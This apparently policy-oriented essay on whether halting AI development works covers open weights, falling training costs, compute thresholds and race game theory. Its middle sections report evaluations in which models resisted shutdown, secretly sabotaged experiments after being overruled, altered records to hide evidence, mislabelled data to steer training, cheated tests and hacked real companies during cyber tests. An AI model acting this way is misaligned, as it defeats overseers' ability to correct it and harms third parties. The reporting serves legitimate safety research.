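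Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A leader that keeps advancing makes it easier for everyone behind to reach a higher level. Stopping the leader may therefore slow distant rivals by more than their own efforts would suggest, though it does little to slow the nearest ones.

### Weights that nobody can take back

If a developer publishes a system's weights, others can run that system without having to build an equivalent. The developer can later take the file off its website, but people who have downloaded it can keep sharing copies, and nobody could be sure of having deleted them all.

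Developers have little time to reconsider publishing a model's weights. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, less than two weeks after launching the model on its own service. Until then, it could have withdrawn K3 much as OpenAI withdrew the model involved in the Hugging Face attack. After publication, a decision by Moonshot's board or an order to Moonshot from the Chinese government could affect only later models.

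People who have a published model's weights can use the model as it is or build on it. They can train it to stop refusing harmful requests, and they can use it to generate training data for other models.

These copies set a minimum level of capability that a later halt can't easily reduce. If governments stopped all development tomorrow, everyone would keep the best open-weight models already published. Whether that is tolerable depends on what those models can do. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had used published security fixes for Firefox to build working attacks on users who hadn't yet received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. A halt agreed after that date would leave this ability publicly available, though software makers could defend against it by delivering fixes faster.

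80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* advises readers to expect whatever worries them about the most powerful American AI to come from China about six months later, and most Chinese companies publish their best models. If a closed model shows a dangerous ability today, governments would have perhaps half a year to act before something similar is free to download, or somewhat longer if the developer has kept the model in-house. After that, stopping the original model would do very little to limit access to that ability.

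Someone who downloads one of the largest models needs expensive hardware to run it, although Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. A downloaded copy also does not improve by itself, so it falls behind as newer systems appear, unless a halt to AI development has prevented them.

Companies can also stop publishing their models. Ho notes that they keep changing their minds about this, and that Meta, once the best-known American advocate of open models, had backed away by early 2026, while Alibaba had shown signs of doing the same. If the leading Chinese developers followed them, companies might catch up with each other as quickly as before while the public waited much longer for an equivalent open model. A later shutdown would then still have an effect, because the public would not yet have a replacement.

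## What does the falling cost of AI do to a halt?

Even if every developer kept its weights private, outsiders with enough money could train an equivalent model, and the amount they need falls every year. Governments could monitor a handful of companies able to spend $1 billion on a training run much more easily than thousands of organisations able to spend $1 million. How long a halt could last therefore depends partly on how fast the cost falls and whether the halt itself would slow that fall.

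### Better methods and cheaper chips

The cost of training a model to a given level of ability has two parts:

cost = FLOP required × price per FLOP

Better training methods and data raise algorithmic efficiency, meaning they reduce the FLOP required. Better chips reduce the price of each FLOP.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of training a program to sort the pictures in a standard image recognition test with 93% accuracy. This cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Over those four years, the performance per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years, which accounts for a fourfold fall in cost. The compute required halved every nine months, which accounts for a further fortyfold fall. Together, these make training about 160 times cheaper, close to the actual figure of roughly 200.

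Researchers mostly agree on how fast computing power gets cheaper. A doubling every two years means that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives 1.5 times a year over six decades. Published estimates of gains in algorithmic efficiency vary much more, from about 3 times a year to 60 times.

### Why the estimates differ

The figure of 3x comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected over 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of five to 14 months. The tests measured how well a model predicts text. The estimate covers only pre-training, when a model learns to do this, and not the later training that teaches it to reason at length.

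Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6x with the method behind Epoch's capability index. They modelled a system's capability score as

C = k log F + b

where F is the training compute, k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared smaller and larger models within three generations of Meta's Llama, since Meta had trained each generation with a single recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute required fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

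That result depends heavily on k, which was estimated from only twelve models. If extra compute helps less, better methods must explain more of the progress. The Llama 2 models alone give 4x a year, and the Llama 3.1 models give 20x. With the margins of error, the range is 1x to 50x.

Aaron Scher used a simpler method in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several levels of ability, he found the least compute anyone had used to reach it and drew a line through the successive records from 2023 to 2025. The compute needed fell by 16x a year on the median line, and by almost 60x a year on an average weighted by his own judgement. Some of the lines pass through only two or three models, and the rates for individual levels range from 2x to 30,000x a year.

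Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 6x paper, objected that most of the result came from two wastefully trained models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Scher removed both and still got 16x and 44x, and Shah withdrew the objection. Shah still objected that developers may tune newer models to the tests, and that reasoning models reach high scores by computing for longer when they answer, which offsets some of the computing saved in training. But he agreed that 3x was too low for this kind of progress. For the following year, he forecast a fall of about 13x on Scher's measure and Scher forecast 20x, though Shah thought the measure would overstate real progress.

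Much of the disagreement arises because Scher was measuring something different from Ho and his co-authors. Scher wanted to know how quickly followers can cheaply reproduce an ability that somebody already has, so he counted models trained on a stronger model's answers. The 6x estimate leaves out models known to have been trained that way, because Ho and his co-authors wanted to isolate the effect of a model's own training compute.

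Anson Ho, who led both Epoch papers, reviews all these figures in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", mainly because companies rarely disclose how much compute they used. Amodei, who can see one company's private figures, guessed about 4x in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

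### From a billion dollars to a million

Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to train today. The cost has to fall a thousandfold to reach $1 million, which takes log(1,000) / log(r) years if efficiency improves by a factor of r each year. The table shows the number of years for each estimate, first with constant chip prices and then with the price of compute halving every two years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years to $1 million, constant chip prices | Years to $1 million, cheaper chips | Months for the compute required to fall tenfold |
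|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 6.3 | 4.8 | 25 |
| 6x | 3.9 | 3.2 | 15 |
| 16x | 2.5 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 60x | 1.7 | 1.6 | 7 |

Cheaper chips save a year and a half at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress and about three months at 16x. A government that controlled chip sales, or even drove prices up, would therefore gain less time if algorithmic progress were fast.

The example includes only the cost of compute. A group with $1 million would also need people who know how to train a large model, and Pilz and colleagues point out that training one is a hard engineering problem in itself.

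### A threshold that has to keep falling

Most existing laws and orders that single out powerful models use a compute threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in President Biden's former executive order on AI. Developers who cross these thresholds take on extra duties, but a halt could use a threshold to ban training instead. Under the plan in Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), states would ban training runs above a threshold and move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored datacenters.

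If a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, governments could ban runs above 10^25 to leave a tenfold margin. If the compute needed to train that model falls 3x a year, the margin lasts 25 months, and at 6x it lasts 15. At 16x it lasts ten months, so governments that revised the limit once a year would act too late. Chip prices don't affect the margin, because the limit is set in operations, not dollars.

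If the compute needed to train a given model falls 6x a year, governments would have to cut the threshold to a sixth of its level every year to keep the same margin. After three years, the threshold would be about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Governments would also have to watch smaller clusters, because a training run that needs 10,000 GPUs today would need only about 46 of the same chips. Barnett thinks that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible at some point, for example if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

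Regulators could at least move faster than legislatures. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends letting regulators revise thresholds quickly, as the European Commission already can under the AI Act without a full vote of parliament. Regulators could set the new threshold by testing what models of a given size can do.

At least until a halt began, regulators would also face pressure to raise the threshold, even as better methods gave them reason to lower it. Developers' budgets are growing, so a fixed threshold covers more models every year, and an overworked regulator would want to cover fewer. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

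Lowering the compute threshold also doesn't limit abilities gained outside the main training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a developer can copy a stronger model, let a model compute for longer when it answers, or adapt an existing model, typically using less than 1% of its original training compute.

### Who gains from efficiency

Cheaper training helps large developers as well as small ones, so it does not necessarily close the gap between them. If methods become ten times as efficient, a university with $1 million can train a model that used to cost $10 million, and a company with $1 billion can train one that used to cost $10 billion. Pilz and colleagues distinguish the access effect, in which more people can reach any given level of ability, from the performance effect, in which each developer can reach a higher level with the same money.

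The biggest spenders will therefore usually reach a new dangerous capability first, and everyone else will get it later. Pilz and colleagues want governments to use the time in between to prepare, for instance by making large developers test for such capabilities and share what they find. The biggest spenders may also pull further ahead, because they keep raising their budgets. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* shows training compute for frontier language models growing about fivefold a year.

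Under a halt, the companies with the most money could no longer use better methods to train stronger models, but everyone below the limit could still use them to catch up. Pilz and colleagues describe a similar effect in tasks where extra performance stops being useful. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so later improvements in efficiency mostly helped those who were behind. The researchers don't discuss a legal limit, but their model implies that under one, more and more people could train systems as capable as those the leaders had when they stopped.

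As with open-weight models that are already public, the harm depends on what the leaders' models can do when the halt begins. If one of them can help design a pandemic virus, the halt only delays the spread of that ability, and the leaders would have no stronger models to defend against it.

### Would a halt slow the fall in cost?

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a halt might also slow algorithmic progress. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training improvements used in two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the inventors had used in their published experiments. About half of the improvements would have been possible with only eight H100s, a common Nvidia datacenter chip. A limit equal to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would also have allowed about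 half. He concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

His method may underestimate the compute that research needs, because published experiments leave out failures and often the later work of checking that an idea still helps in a large model. The compute used to develop a new improvement has also been growing by about 2.5x a year. If that continues, the median improvement in 2028 will need hardware equal to roughly 1,000 H100s, so a strict limit would hinder research more than it would have in the past.

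Barnett also counts every improvement equally, although a few matter far more than the rest. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team found that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Both findings could be right. For example, the inventors of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, trained it on one machine with eight GPUs, but its advantage grows with the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that at 10^15 FLOP the transformer was about six times as efficient as the design it replaced, and at thirty times that compute it was 26 times as efficient.

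If most major improvements are like this, people limited to small training runs could still discover them but would get only a small part of the saving. A low threshold would then lose effectiveness more slowly than the table suggests. But Gundlach and colleagues ran only small experiments and had to extrapolate about 100,000-fold to reach the scale of recent models. Ho also suspects that much of the recent gain comes from better training data, which may depend less on scale.

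Extra researchers might make up for the lost compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tests this with two economic models. In the baseline model, labour substitutes well for compute, but in the other, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, extra labour achieves almost nothing without more compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that progress depends on experiments, and calculates that halving the growth of compute would cut the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete by 45 to 50%.

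Researchers measured all the rates in the table while companies were building ever larger models, so they are probably too high for a world that had banned large training runs. But there is little reason to expect progress to stop. Barnett's 2026 paper says that governments would probably also have to restrict some research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He suggests interviewing researchers regularly, and notes that fairly few people can advance the frontier, so a secret programme would struggle to hire them unnoticed. This monitoring would work much less well if AI systems could do the research themselves, since a halt on training might still allow people to run existing models.

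### Copying, and the cost of running a model

Some of the savings at the faster rates come from copying stronger models. Epoch AI describes DistilBERT, an early small model that kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it copied, using about 3% of the training compute.

The 16x and 60x rates therefore apply to abilities that already exist. If governments stopped development before anyone had trained a dangerous model, a secret project would have to be the first to train one, and the lower estimates would better predict how quickly its costs fell. If they stopped afterwards, copies of the model or its outputs might help others reproduce it. So for a halt meant to last, stopping a year earlier could gain more than one extra year.

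Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett says that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. A small group with stolen weights could therefore use the model without appearing on a list of large datacenters, but the group could not run many copies at once. Replacing the work of thousands of programmers or scientists would still take a large cluster, which inspectors would be more likely to find.

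This cost is falling as well. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on difficult tests fell 5x to 10x a year, counting all the text a model produces on the way to its answer. At those rates, work that costs $1 million today would cost between $1,000 and $8,000 in three years. Better algorithms account for only about 3x a year. The rest comes from better chips and competition between sellers, and a halt could weaken both.

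A model that takes less compute to train isn't always cheaper to run. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one outperformed the older with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to use because it wrote much more text before answering. He doubts that such costs would deter an attacker, and cites a study in which a model produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah replies that today's models are still far from catastrophic abilities, and that running costs do matter on the hardest tasks these models can usefully do.

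### When destruction becomes cheap

Bostrom has considered what would happen if a destructive technology became so cheap that almost anyone could use it. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, individuals and small groups can make weapons as destructive as nuclear bombs. His paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* makes the general claim that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization has left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, the police cannot reliably stop people before they act, countries cannot reliably cooperate on global dangers, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would choose destruction.

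This case is so difficult because of the number of people involved. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use such a weapon. If only fifty people can make it, very likely none of them would use it. If a million can, about ten will try to use it, and the police, however good, would have to stop all ten.

If efficiency improves 6x a year and chip prices stay constant, a capability that costs $1 billion today would cost $1,000 in under eight years. Extending the trend that far is questionable because it is based on so few models. Ho points out that at 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although their designs are not very different. Some abilities may also have a minimum cost.

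Aeon's essay on the hypothesis leaves open whether it is true, but says it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is more sceptical that technology is making the world vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Inspectors can visit datacenters, but to enforce a halt against anyone with a gaming computer, governments would have to take the drastic step of monitoring what people do at home.

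## How much risk does stopping one developer remove?

Suppose six developers each have a 5% chance per year of losing control of a system, and their failures are independent, so one failure makes another no more or less likely. The chance that all six get through the year safely is 0.95 to the sixth power, or 73.5%, so the total risk is 26.5%. If one developer stops, the other five still have a combined risk of 22.6%. Stopping one developer therefore removes just under four percentage points, about a seventh of the total.

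The 5% yearly risk per developer is invented, since nobody can yet measure the real figure. The benefit of stopping one developer also shrinks the longer the others continue. Over ten years at these rates, the chance of at least one failure is 95% with six developers and 92% with five. If a new company replaces the one that stopped, the yearly risk returns to 26.5%.

### Unequal developers and shared faults

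The answer changes a great deal if some developers are more careless or more advanced than others, or if all their systems have the same fault.

| Assumption | Risk that year if nobody stops | Risk that year if one developer stops |
|---|---|---|
| Six independent developers at 5% each | 26.5% | 22.6% |
| One developer at 20% and five at 1%; the 20% developer stops | 23.9% | 4.9% |
| One developer at 20% and five at 1%; a 1% developer stops | 23.9% | 23.2% |
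| One developer six months ahead of five others; the leader stops | 16.4% | 12.0% |
| A 5% chance of a fault that all six share | 5% | 5% |

If one careless developer causes most of the danger, stopping that developer removes most of it, and stopping anyone else achieves almost nothing.

In the example with a leader, each developer again has a 5% yearly risk, but only once its system is capable enough to be dangerous. The leader's system is at that level from the start, and the other five reach it halfway through the year. Stopping the leader removes all the risk for the six months the others take to catch up. After that, the five followers together have the same 22.6% yearly risk as in the first row.

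For the shared fault, suppose there is a 5% chance that the standard way of training AI produces a system nobody can control once it passes a certain level of ability. If so, all six developers lose control, and if not, none do. Each developer's risk is still 5%, but the total risk is also only 5%, because the failures all happen together. Stopping one developer doesn't change that figure. It can at most delay the disaster, and only if that developer was ahead. Yudkowsky, who believes nobody knows how to make such a system safe, would put the chance of a shared fault far higher than 5%, but stopping one developer would still do no more than delay the disaster.

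### Do different developers' models fail alike?

Different developers' systems are likely to share faults, because developers use many of the same published methods, train on much of the same text and sometimes copy each other's models. Researchers call the result algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier evidence for the "component sharing hypothesis", the idea that systems built on the same model or the same data tend to fail the same people.

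According to *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), separately trained models often give very similar answers, but whether they agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. For example, independent models may all answer an easy question the same way because they all get it right. The result also depends on which models and questions the researchers choose. This research covers ordinary answers and decisions, so tests that try to provoke misbehaviour are more relevant here.

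Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a free tool that uses one AI model to try to provoke misbehaviour from another over a long simulated conversation. Tests of 14 leading models in 111 scenarios produced deception, attempts to undermine oversight and help with human misuse. The rates differed between developers. For deceiving users, Anthropic scored Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at about 0.07 and its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 0.01, where lower is better.

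A larger test followed in January 2026, with 181 scenarios and judges from three developers. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were the least likely to take drastic action that nobody had asked for. xAI's Grok 4 stood out for taking such action and then misrepresenting it when questioned. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the best overall results and performed about equally well.

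Anthropic has an interest in how its models compare, but a mostly academic team also found large differences. In *AM-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models simulated office jobs in seven industries. While doing routine tasks, a model would come across a threat, such as a plan to shut it down, and an opportunity to respond harmfully. The researchers ran each of 35 scenarios 25 times per model. Misbehavior rates differed by 62 percentage points between the best and worst models. Two Gemini models misbehaved most and Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly at all, but models from almost every family misbehaved at least sometimes.

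### The same model can be best and worst

The most detailed comparison is in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration that included researchers from Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute.

In one scenario, a model working as a research agent at an AI company objects to an experiment, but its managers overrule it. The researchers counted how often it secretly sabotaged the experiment, and how often it interfered without permission but told the team. In another scenario, a founder who is closing his company asks the model to tidy up records that show a suspicious payment to himself. The researchers counted how often the model altered records in ways that could hide the evidence.

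They also asked models to judge transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the judges were warned that this label would help train future models not to refuse. The table gives results for one model from each of five developers.

| Model | Secret sabotage | Open interference | Altered records | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1% |
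| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 (DeepSeek) | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 12% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 14% |

Which model looks most dangerous depends on the behaviour being measured. Gemini was by far the worst for secret sabotage but the best at labelling honestly. Opus 4.8 almost never altered the records, but it gave the wrong label about three-quarters of the time. A government that wanted to stop only the riskiest developer would have trouble choosing one from these results.

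Lynch and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank models. They were looking for failures and adjusted the scenarios against particular models, so other models might have failed just as often in scenarios adjusted for them. The samples are also small. By their statistical method, a model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could still have a true misbehavior rate of up to about 16%. Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs that it might be in a test, which makes it harder to know what it would do in a real job.

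The labelling experiment gives clearer evidence of a fault shared by one company's models. All five Claude models mislabelled transcripts 62% to 86% of the time, compared with 1% to 14% for other developers' models. When the researchers reversed the warning, so that the "compliant" label would discourage refusals, Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%, which shows that the stated effect on training was influencing its labels. The transcripts all involved refusals that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so other companies' models might do the same on subjects they treat as more important. But shutting down one Claude model would have left the same tendency in the other four.

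A test of whether models accept being shut down had a similarly mixed result. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

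Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, concludes that the problem lies largely with one of 13 models. He adds that a team at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Models from two developers therefore had the same fault at first, but this simple correction worked much better on one developer's models than on the other's.

These results fall between complete independence and a single fault common to all developers. Most models misbehave in some of the same situations, but at very different rates. If half of each developer's 5% risk came from a shared fault and half from faults of its own, the total risk would be 16.6% with six developers and 14.4% with five. Stopping one developer would then remove about two percentage points instead of four. The half-and-half split is only a guess, and today's tests can't detect a fault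 that appears only in much more capable systems.

### The test incidents of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI was the first, disclosing the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. Meta and Moonshot also reported incidents. In September, The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) covered a case from May.

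Many of the incidents had a common cause outside the models, which makes them weaker evidence of a shared fault in the models than they first appear. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all used Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models before release, and Irregular had accidentally left internet access available in a test. It had also named a fictional target after what turned out to be a real web domain. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its customers' disclosures all refer to the same underlying issue, and that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. It doesn't think they reveal much about any particular model.

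Counting these as four separate failures of four developers' models would therefore be a mistake. But Irregular has an interest in playing down the number of incidents, and The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular's account didn't give a total.

The contractor's error explains the models' internet access better than what they did with it. Irregular had told them where to find the target inside the simulation, and in the vast majority of runs they stayed there. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the models compounded the error by acting in powerful and unexpected ways, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. But Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, so Claude had some reason to treat whatever it found as part of the exercise. Semafor points out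 that developers also switch off many safeguards in such tests to measure what a model can do. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked this behaviour.

The Hugging Face breach happened in OpenAI's own testing and did not involve Irregular's mistake. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) explains that OpenAI's models were trying to cheat on a test, whereas Anthropic found no sign of this in its own models. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) includes Moonshot's case and argues that the companies' controls failed in different ways.

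Britain's AI Security Institute also found 19 events in which models went beyond what its testers had authorised. OpenAI (2026) says two involved its GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access but hadn't told the models how they could use it. Models from different developers again overstepped in the same test, this time without Irregular's error. Unclear instructions may have contributed, which would again be a fault in the test.

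The models differed more in what they did once they had evidence that a target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 suspected it was on the real internet but then reasoned that it was not. A newer model that Anthropic was using only for internal research stopped. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports Google as saying that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) contrasts Gemini with Claude on this point, but Anthropic's account supports the contrast for only some Claude models. Anthropic cautions that three uncontrolled incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

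The incidents are therefore better evidence that developers share suppliers and testing practices than that their models share a deep flaw. This distinction affects how much risk closing one developer would remove less than it might seem, because if Anthropic had closed in June, Irregular's faulty test would still have been there for OpenAI, Meta and Google.

### Does it depend on who builds it?

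Amodei argues that the risk of a developer causing a disaster depends heavily on how it trains its models, how well it can see what is happening inside them, and whether it is willing to hold one back. He therefore disagrees with treating each developer as having a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, some developers pose more risk than others, and stopping a careful one removes little risk.

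He also argues that a careful company makes its rivals safer, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Rivals can adopt its published safety methods, and they may copy its practices to compete for staff. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few people do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Closing Anthropic would remove that influence along with the company's own risk.

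Anthropic's influence on its rivals would have to be fairly strong to justify the company's existence on these grounds alone. Suppose Anthropic has a 5% yearly risk, and its example reduces the risk at each of five rivals from 6% to 5%. The combined yearly risk is 26.5% with Anthropic and 26.6% without it, so the two effects nearly cancel out. A company with a much lower risk of its own would need to influence its rivals much less.

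The tests found large differences between models, which gives some support to Amodei's view that choices matter. But the differences don't show that one company has made the right choices throughout, as the labelling results and Opus 4.7's conduct make clear. Amodei also runs one of the companies whose existence the argument defends.

### "If we stop, someone worse will build it"

Amodei's case is a version of the replaceability argument, in which a developer reasons that someone less careful would build the technology anyway, so stopping would increase the danger. Anthropic takes a related view of pauses. According to Scientific American, it says a pause would hold only if the industry's leading laboratories took part.

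Suppose Alder has a 5% yearly risk and the company that would replace it has an 8% yearly risk. If the replacement is certain and immediate, stopping Alder raises the risk from 5% to 8%. If the chance of a replacement is 50%, stopping Alder lowers the expected risk to 4%. At these rates, letting Alder continue is safer only if the chance of a replacement is above 62.5%.

Rivals might only partly replace Alder, because some of its staff would leave the field, some investors would put their money elsewhere, and rivals might not take on all its projects. But, as Yudkowsky argues, rivals would buy the chips Alder no longer needed.

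A replacement can also take months to arrive. At the end of July 2026, Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security predicted that China would have an equivalent of Anthropic's Mythos by the end of the year or early the next, which was five to eight months away (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*). If Alder's replacement arrives after six months and then adds 8% risk a year, its total risk does not catch up with what Alder would have added, at 5% a year, until about 16 months after the stop. During those months the world is safer on balance, and safety researchers have more time.

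A more basic problem is that the replaceability argument works only if Alder's presence keeps Birch out or makes Birch safer. Birch may already be building its own system. If so, its 8% risk exists whether or not Alder stops, and Alder adds to the total risk by continuing. Someone who believes that rivals will build dangerous AI whatever anyone else does can't also claim that Alder is holding them back.

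Alder's presence may even make its rivals more dangerous. Each new developer publishes methods, trains staff who later move elsewhere and gives the others a reason to hurry. Amodei himself accepts that a leading company accelerates the field. If Alder's presence raised the risk at each of five rivals from 5% to 6%, the total risk would be 30.3% with Alder and 22.6% without it. Stopping Alder would then remove nearly eight percentage points, about twice as much as in the first example. This assumes that the rivals would slow down again if Alder stopped.

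Every developer can also make the replaceability argument about the others. If six companies each believe they are the most careful, all six continue, although at most one of them can be right.

### What a shutdown can still do

Shutting down an AI system ends the harm it is doing now, such as an attack on people's computers, even if another developer will soon build a similar system. When Britain's AI Security Institute noticed a problem on 28 July, it stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour.

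A stop also gives other developers a chance to learn from the failure. In July, a single disclosure led to the discovery of hidden failures at several other companies in under two weeks. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, and Anthropic began its review two days later. By 24 July, Anthropic had identified all three of its own incidents, although the earliest dated back to April and the two victims it could reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about a separate OpenAI incident on 29 July. Google learned of its May incident at the end of July.

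In the example with six developers, suppose one stops and publishes what went wrong, and the other five use this to reduce their own risk from 5% to 4% each. The total risk falls from 26.5% to 18.5%. About half of that reduction comes from the stop and half from the published information. Publishing is likely to help most when the developers have the same fault, which is also when the stop reduces the total risk least.

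A company can publish a fault without shutting anything down, and if it quietly deletes a model, its rivals may learn nothing. Google decided its incident did not require public disclosure, and the incident became widely known only after press reports in September. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official quoted by Gallagher and colleagues, pointed out that Anthropic found its incidents because it looked for them, and said, "We actually have no idea how widespread autonomous AI hacking is."

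## Why might developers who fear the danger keep building?

A developer can believe that AI may kill everyone and still keep building it. If it stops but its rivals don't, most of the danger may remain, and the developer gives up much of its chance of winning the race. Researchers study this choice with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

### Two dilemmas

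Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, are equally close to building a superintelligent system. Each can either race or pause to make its system as safe as possible. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of finishing first, and the winner's system is safe. If only one races, it has an 82% chance of finishing first. If a company that raced finishes first, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both companies.

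A safe win is worth 100 points and a safe loss is worth nothing. The table shows Alder's average score for two levels of harm from a catastrophe. The scores follow the payoff formula in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which models two rival states.

| Alder | Birch | Alder's score if a catastrophe costs 100 | Alder's score if a catastrophe costs 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
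| Pauses | Pauses | 50 | 50 |
| Races | Pauses | 57 | 33 |
| Pauses | Races | 6 | −19 |
| Races | Races | 28 | −3 |

If a catastrophe means a loss of 100 points, Alder does better by racing whatever Birch does. If Birch pauses, Alder gets 57 points by racing and 50 by pausing. If Birch races, Alder gets 28 by racing and 6 by pausing. Birch faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 28 each, although they would have got 50 each by pausing together. A promise to pause wouldn't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because each company would gain by breaking the promise.

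If a catastrophe means a loss of 300 points, Alder does better by pausing if Birch pauses (50 points against 33) and by racing if Birch races (−3 against −19). This is a trust dilemma. Whether both pause or both race, neither company gains by switching alone, so the result depends on what each expects the other to do. Alder should pause if it thinks Birch is at least 48% likely to pause.

Alder would have to fear catastrophe very strongly to pause alone, because pausing alone makes the world only slightly safer. If Birch is racing, a pause by Alder cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 12% but also cuts Alder's chance of winning from 50% to 18%. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma when a catastrophe means a loss of about 160 points. Alder would pause against a rival that was certain to race only if that loss were above about 890 points.

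People who call an AI race unavoidable usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. If the race does fit that model, a lasting pause needs penalties that outweigh the gains from cheating. If it is a trust dilemma instead, good evidence that the other side is pausing might be enough for each side to pause.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known mathematical model of AI races. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its precautions. The team with the highest score wins, and its level of precautions is the probability that its AI is safe.

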